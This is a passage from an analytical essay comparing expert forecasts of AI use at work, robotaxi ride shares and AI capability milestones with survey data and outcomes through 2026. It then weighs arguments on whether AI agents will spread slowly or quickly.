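The institute plans to settle the question with the same national survey or a similar one. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track AI use through the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 working-age Americans online each quarter. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours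 workers said they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

The next survey, in August 2026, broke the trend. The share of hours assisted was 5.3%, and the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs fell to 40.5%, from 45% in May, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. With about 3,500 workers in each survey, chance alone would not usually produce a fall of 4.5 percentage points, but the mix of people who answer an online survey can also change from one quarter to the next.

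That one survey greatly affects any extrapolation. The table shows the record extended from November 2024 to the end of 2030, with and without the August figure.

| Method | Using data up to May 2026 | Using data up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13% | 8% |
| Constant percentage growth | 23% | 10% |

The experts' 18% is well above both straight lines, so they had allowed for acceleration that simple extrapolation misses. Their forecast of 8% for 2027 needs no acceleration if the May figure is right, since a straight line through it reaches 8.5% in November 2027. A line through the August figure reaches only 6.2% by then. Rising from 8% to 18% in the following three years would take 3.3 points a year, more than twice the pace between November 2024 and May 2026.

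Changes in a survey can also look like changes in use. St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* put the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024 at 28%. The bank later revised its 2024 results because the order of the questions had changed, and it now gives 33% for that month. Estimates also differ between surveys. Around the time of the August 2026 survey, CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported Census Bureau data in which about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job. A forecast of 50% that didn't name a survey could be judged too high or too low, depending on which survey was used.

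The figure for hours is even rougher. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that workers report whether they used AI on one, several or all of their workdays, and choose a range for their daily time using it, such as one to four hours. Someone who chooses that range for all five days of a 40-hour week may have used AI for 5 to 20 hours, and the survey records the midpoint, 12.5. If that person's use rises from 1.5 to 3.5 hours a day, the recorded figure doesn't change.

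The survey also asks about time spent actively using AI. A worker who spends ten minutes giving an AI agent a job and then leaves it to run for three hours may report only ten minutes. As agents do more work unattended, the survey could miss much of the increase.

### Driverless rides

The panel also forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. The share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, who helped write the LEAP paper. Mayland looked at Waymo's growth and assumed the share would keep doubling every year.

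| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% |

The experts' figures imply that the share would triple every year until 2027 and then grow by about 40% a year. Mayland suspected that the experts had assumed driverless services would expand as fast as AI improved. Mayland thought companies would first have to build the cars and deal with regulations city by city, and warned that a single year of flat growth would change the forecast dramatically.

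Waymo's growth in its largest reported market has been slower than either forecast requires. Its weekly rides in California rose 50% in the year to September 2026. New cities and other companies will add to the national total, but 7.3% in 2027 now looks hard to reach.

The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than three for 2027 but are almost the same for 2030, so the 2027 result will show much more about whose reasoning was better. By 2030 both could be right, or an accident or a change in regulation could have made both wrong.

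### Forecasts of what AI could do

The panel's forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low on several questions where the outcome is already known or nearly so.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
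| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the programming forecast, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook almost at once. A reader noted in a comment on the article that the test had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. This makes the miss less dramatic than it looks, but the experts had still expected the best model to solve about two in 2026 and five in 2030.

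The second row uses METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a baseline of 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

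By 2025, people had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven, in November.

Formally, the panel's question is still open. It requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland gave only a 2% probability for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. Some experts who gave lower probabilities for 2030 may have expected a proof by then but doubted that the institute would accept it in time.

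If experts gave an event a 20% or 60% chance, its outcome alone cannot show that they were wrong. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, though the Forecasting Research Institute may have highlighted the most striking ones. In an earlier tournament, the institute scored 38 questions that it could settle by mid-2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

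Some company leaders did better on mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI published its solution about 20 months later. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement more weight than any other evidence, but wondered whether it was exaggerated. The robotaxi forecasts in the previous section show that one success doesn't make such statements reliable.

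The experts have raised their expectations slightly since the first survey. On a ten-level scale of how important a technology is to society, with electricity at level 8, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

AI improved faster than the panel expected, but its use at work has not exceeded the panel's forecast. If limited ability had been the main constraint, use should have exceeded the forecast too. Firms and workers may need longer to make use of new abilities than the panel assumed. Or use may catch up later, since some of the largest improvements came in 2026.

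### Many users, few hours

The growth in AI-assisted work hours has come mostly from new users. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that users' average time on AI at work stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026.

By a rough calculation, the experts' median 2030 forecast of 18% of work hours won't be met unless people use AI for more of their work. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used AI in a given week, and AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, AI assisted 16% of their hours (6.3/39.2), or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. If every worker in the country used AI that much, the national share would still be only 16%.

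Bick and colleagues also asked almost 14,000 workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupations. Workers said which tasks they did and which of those they regularly did with AI. The results, which the researchers describe as "widespread but shallow", look like this:

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations above this level | Tasks above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 80% | over 40% |
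| 50% | 40% | under 3% |
| 70% | about 16% | none |

Most computer programmers use AI for something, but there is no single task that nearly all of them use it for. People who do almost the same work often make different choices about using it.

The researchers explain this with a threshold model. A worker uses AI for a task when the productivity gain outweighs the difficulty of using it. The gain a worker needs, or threshold, depends partly on the task, such as whether it involves confidential data, and partly on the worker's skills and experience. As in the falling-price example, a steady improvement in AI could bring in few people or many, depending on how many have thresholds just above the current gain.

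Predictions based on what AI could do in an occupation are an uneven guide to how many of its workers use AI. Depending on the method, they explain between 5% and 53% of the variation between occupations. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants, whose work involves sensitive records, had a predicted rate of 61%, but only 16.8% use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%) use it at about twice the predicted rate. The researchers think that people with more freedom over how they work find unforeseen uses for AI.

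Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Bick and colleagues suggest that once people have put in the effort to learn the tool, they find it easier to apply elsewhere, so they could use it for more tasks even if AI stopped improving. Part of the pattern may arise because enthusiasts start earlier and use AI for more things. But Bick and colleagues also found that workers whose jobs make them likely to use AI are more likely to use it outside work, as one would expect if experience matters.

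The average user's hours have not risen, but people may still use AI more as they gain experience. New users keep joining, and if they start with an hour or two a week, they pull the average down while experienced users increase their hours. Following the same workers for two years would show whether this is happening.

Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that most companies have given workers access to AI tools but have not worked out what to do next. A company that buys every employee a subscription can count itself as an adopter long before anyone's job changes.

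### Did coding agents cross a threshold?

The best sign of a sudden rise in use comes from software. Coding agents can write a program, run it and correct errors with little supervision. Bick and colleagues give the share of work hours that generative AI assisted in computer and mathematical occupations:

| Quarter | Share of work hours assisted |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 9.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 9.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 11.9% |
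| Q3 2025 | 10.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 15.1% |

The share was almost the same at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, then rose by more than half in six months. We would expect this pattern if agents became reliable enough for many developers at about the same time. A count of users would not have shown this rise, because much of it probably came from people who already used AI. About 80% of programmers and software developers used AI at work during the surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

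The sample is too small to settle the question. If about 4% of workers have such jobs, each survey includes roughly 140 of them. Someone who uses AI for more than four hours of every eight-hour day counts as using it for 75% of their hours. Replacing ten people in the sample who don't use AI with ten such users would produce the whole rise since the end of 2025. The share also rose in the second quarter of 2025 and then fell back. The survey also doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots.

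OpenAI's internal figures from the previous section support the same conclusion. The share of two- to four-hour tasks that its researchers' agents finished doubled between March and October 2026. Those researchers are unusually skilled users with a great deal of computing power, so they may have passed their thresholds well before most programmers.

Software is also a favourable case for adopting AI agents, because developers can often check an agent's work by running automatic tests, and the code is already on a computer, where the agent can read and change it.

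Consumers have shown much less interest in agents that run errands. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, reports that Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that people used agents to order 500 of the deliveries and four of the rides, or fewer than two orders in a million. Ordering a car through an app takes only a few taps, so even a perfectly reliable agent would save very little. But Meta's Muse agent reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks.

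Businesses have had mixed results too. Olson cites a review by the research firm Gartner in which fewer than 10% of companies' AI agent projects produced a "robust" return. Australia's Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, but kept them when calls increased after it introduced AI agents. Investors in data centres are betting on much wider use. Olson estimates that the use of agents would have to grow by 2,000–3,000% to justify the spending.

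### Why diffusion might stay slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known researchers who expect AI to spread slowly. Narayanan also helped write the LEAP paper. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, places them in a group that expects it will take more than ten years for AI to reliably complete many work tasks. The group argues that AI systems are brittle, do not learn well from the situation they are in, mishandle unusual cases and are held back by the way organisations work.

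The argument is strong because several of these obstacles take time to overcome, however quickly AI improves. A hospital that introduces an agent for its records may see a dangerous kind of error only once in several months, so it needs months of use to learn how often such errors occur. It also has to decide who checks the agent's work and who is responsible for mistakes, and then persuade its staff, insurer and regulator. Another hospital's experience helps, but that hospital will have different records and rules. An agent that cannot learn on the job may also repeat a mistake the day after someone corrects it, whereas a new employee would remember the correction.

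The survey data fit this view well. The 50% time horizon of leading models grew about 13-fold between early 2025 and May 2026. Over almost the same period, the time each user spent on AI at work hardly changed. Driverless cars could also complete impressive trips many years before they carried large numbers of passengers.

The argument depends partly on the brittleness and poor learning of current systems, which developers may fix. It would then rest on the organisations alone. By some measures, people have also taken up AI quickly. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to the Harvard tracker's estimate.

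### Why capable agents might remove the barriers

The opposing view is that earlier technologies are a poor guide because none could help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but a capable agent could write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, work out what undocumented code does, test its own output and show employees how to use it. It could also operate existing programs through the same screens a person uses, so the company would not have to replace them.

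The earlier formula for automating a task shows how much difference this could make. In that example, a firm with a free model needed 4,000 tasks a year to break even. If better agents cut the yearly cost of integration from $40,000 to $10,000 and the cost of checking each task from $8 to $4, each task would save $14 instead of $10. The firm would then break even at about 710 tasks a year, so many much smaller firms would adopt. In the threshold model of Bick and colleagues, such an improvement both increases the gain from using AI and lowers the cost, so more workers would adopt than if only one changed.

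Competition could also spread AI without existing organisations changing first. A new accounting firm could build its work around agents from the start and charge less than established firms, which would then have to adapt or lose customers. On this view, how easily new companies can replace existing ones matters more than how slowly a typical company changes. The rise in software use in early 2026 is the best evidence so far that people respond quickly when agents become good enough.

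But even if an agent prepares a hospital's safety case, a regulator still has to approve it and patients still have to trust the result. The argument is therefore strongest for work that a firm can check and change by itself, and weakest for work such as medicine and driving, where other people must also accept the change. These limits apply to new competitors as well as existing firms.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Better benchmark scores will therefore do little to resolve the dispute. Some forecasters take a middle position, such as the view quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* that AI will change the economy faster than almost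 anything before it, but that adoption and job losses may still be surprisingly slow.

### Which observations would favour each side?

The total share of work hours is a poor test, because it can rise through millions of new users who each do very little with AI. Other observations would separate the two positions better:

| Observation | Expected if diffusion stays slow | Expected if agents remove barriers |
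|---|---|---|
| Hours of AI use per user | Flat, or rising gradually over years | A clear rise within months of better agents |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | Use settles near 15% of hours or falls back | Use keeps rising, and other office jobs follow |
| Jobs with sensitive records | Use stays far below what AI could do | Use rises wherever the obstacle was technical |
| Firms that gain most | Those that spent years reorganising | New firms, and firms that changed little else |

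Timing would be especially informative. If use jumped soon after the release of a better agent, in firms that had changed nothing else, it would be hard to argue that reorganisation was the main constraint. If the agent produced large gains only in firms that had already changed their procedures, the case for slow diffusion would be much stronger.

Evidence from a single occupation would not settle the question, since both sides could explain rapid adoption in software, where work is easy to check. Accounting or insurance claims would be a better test, because mistakes there are costlier and harder to find. Researchers would also need company records of how much work agents finish without anyone redoing it, because the survey measures only active use.
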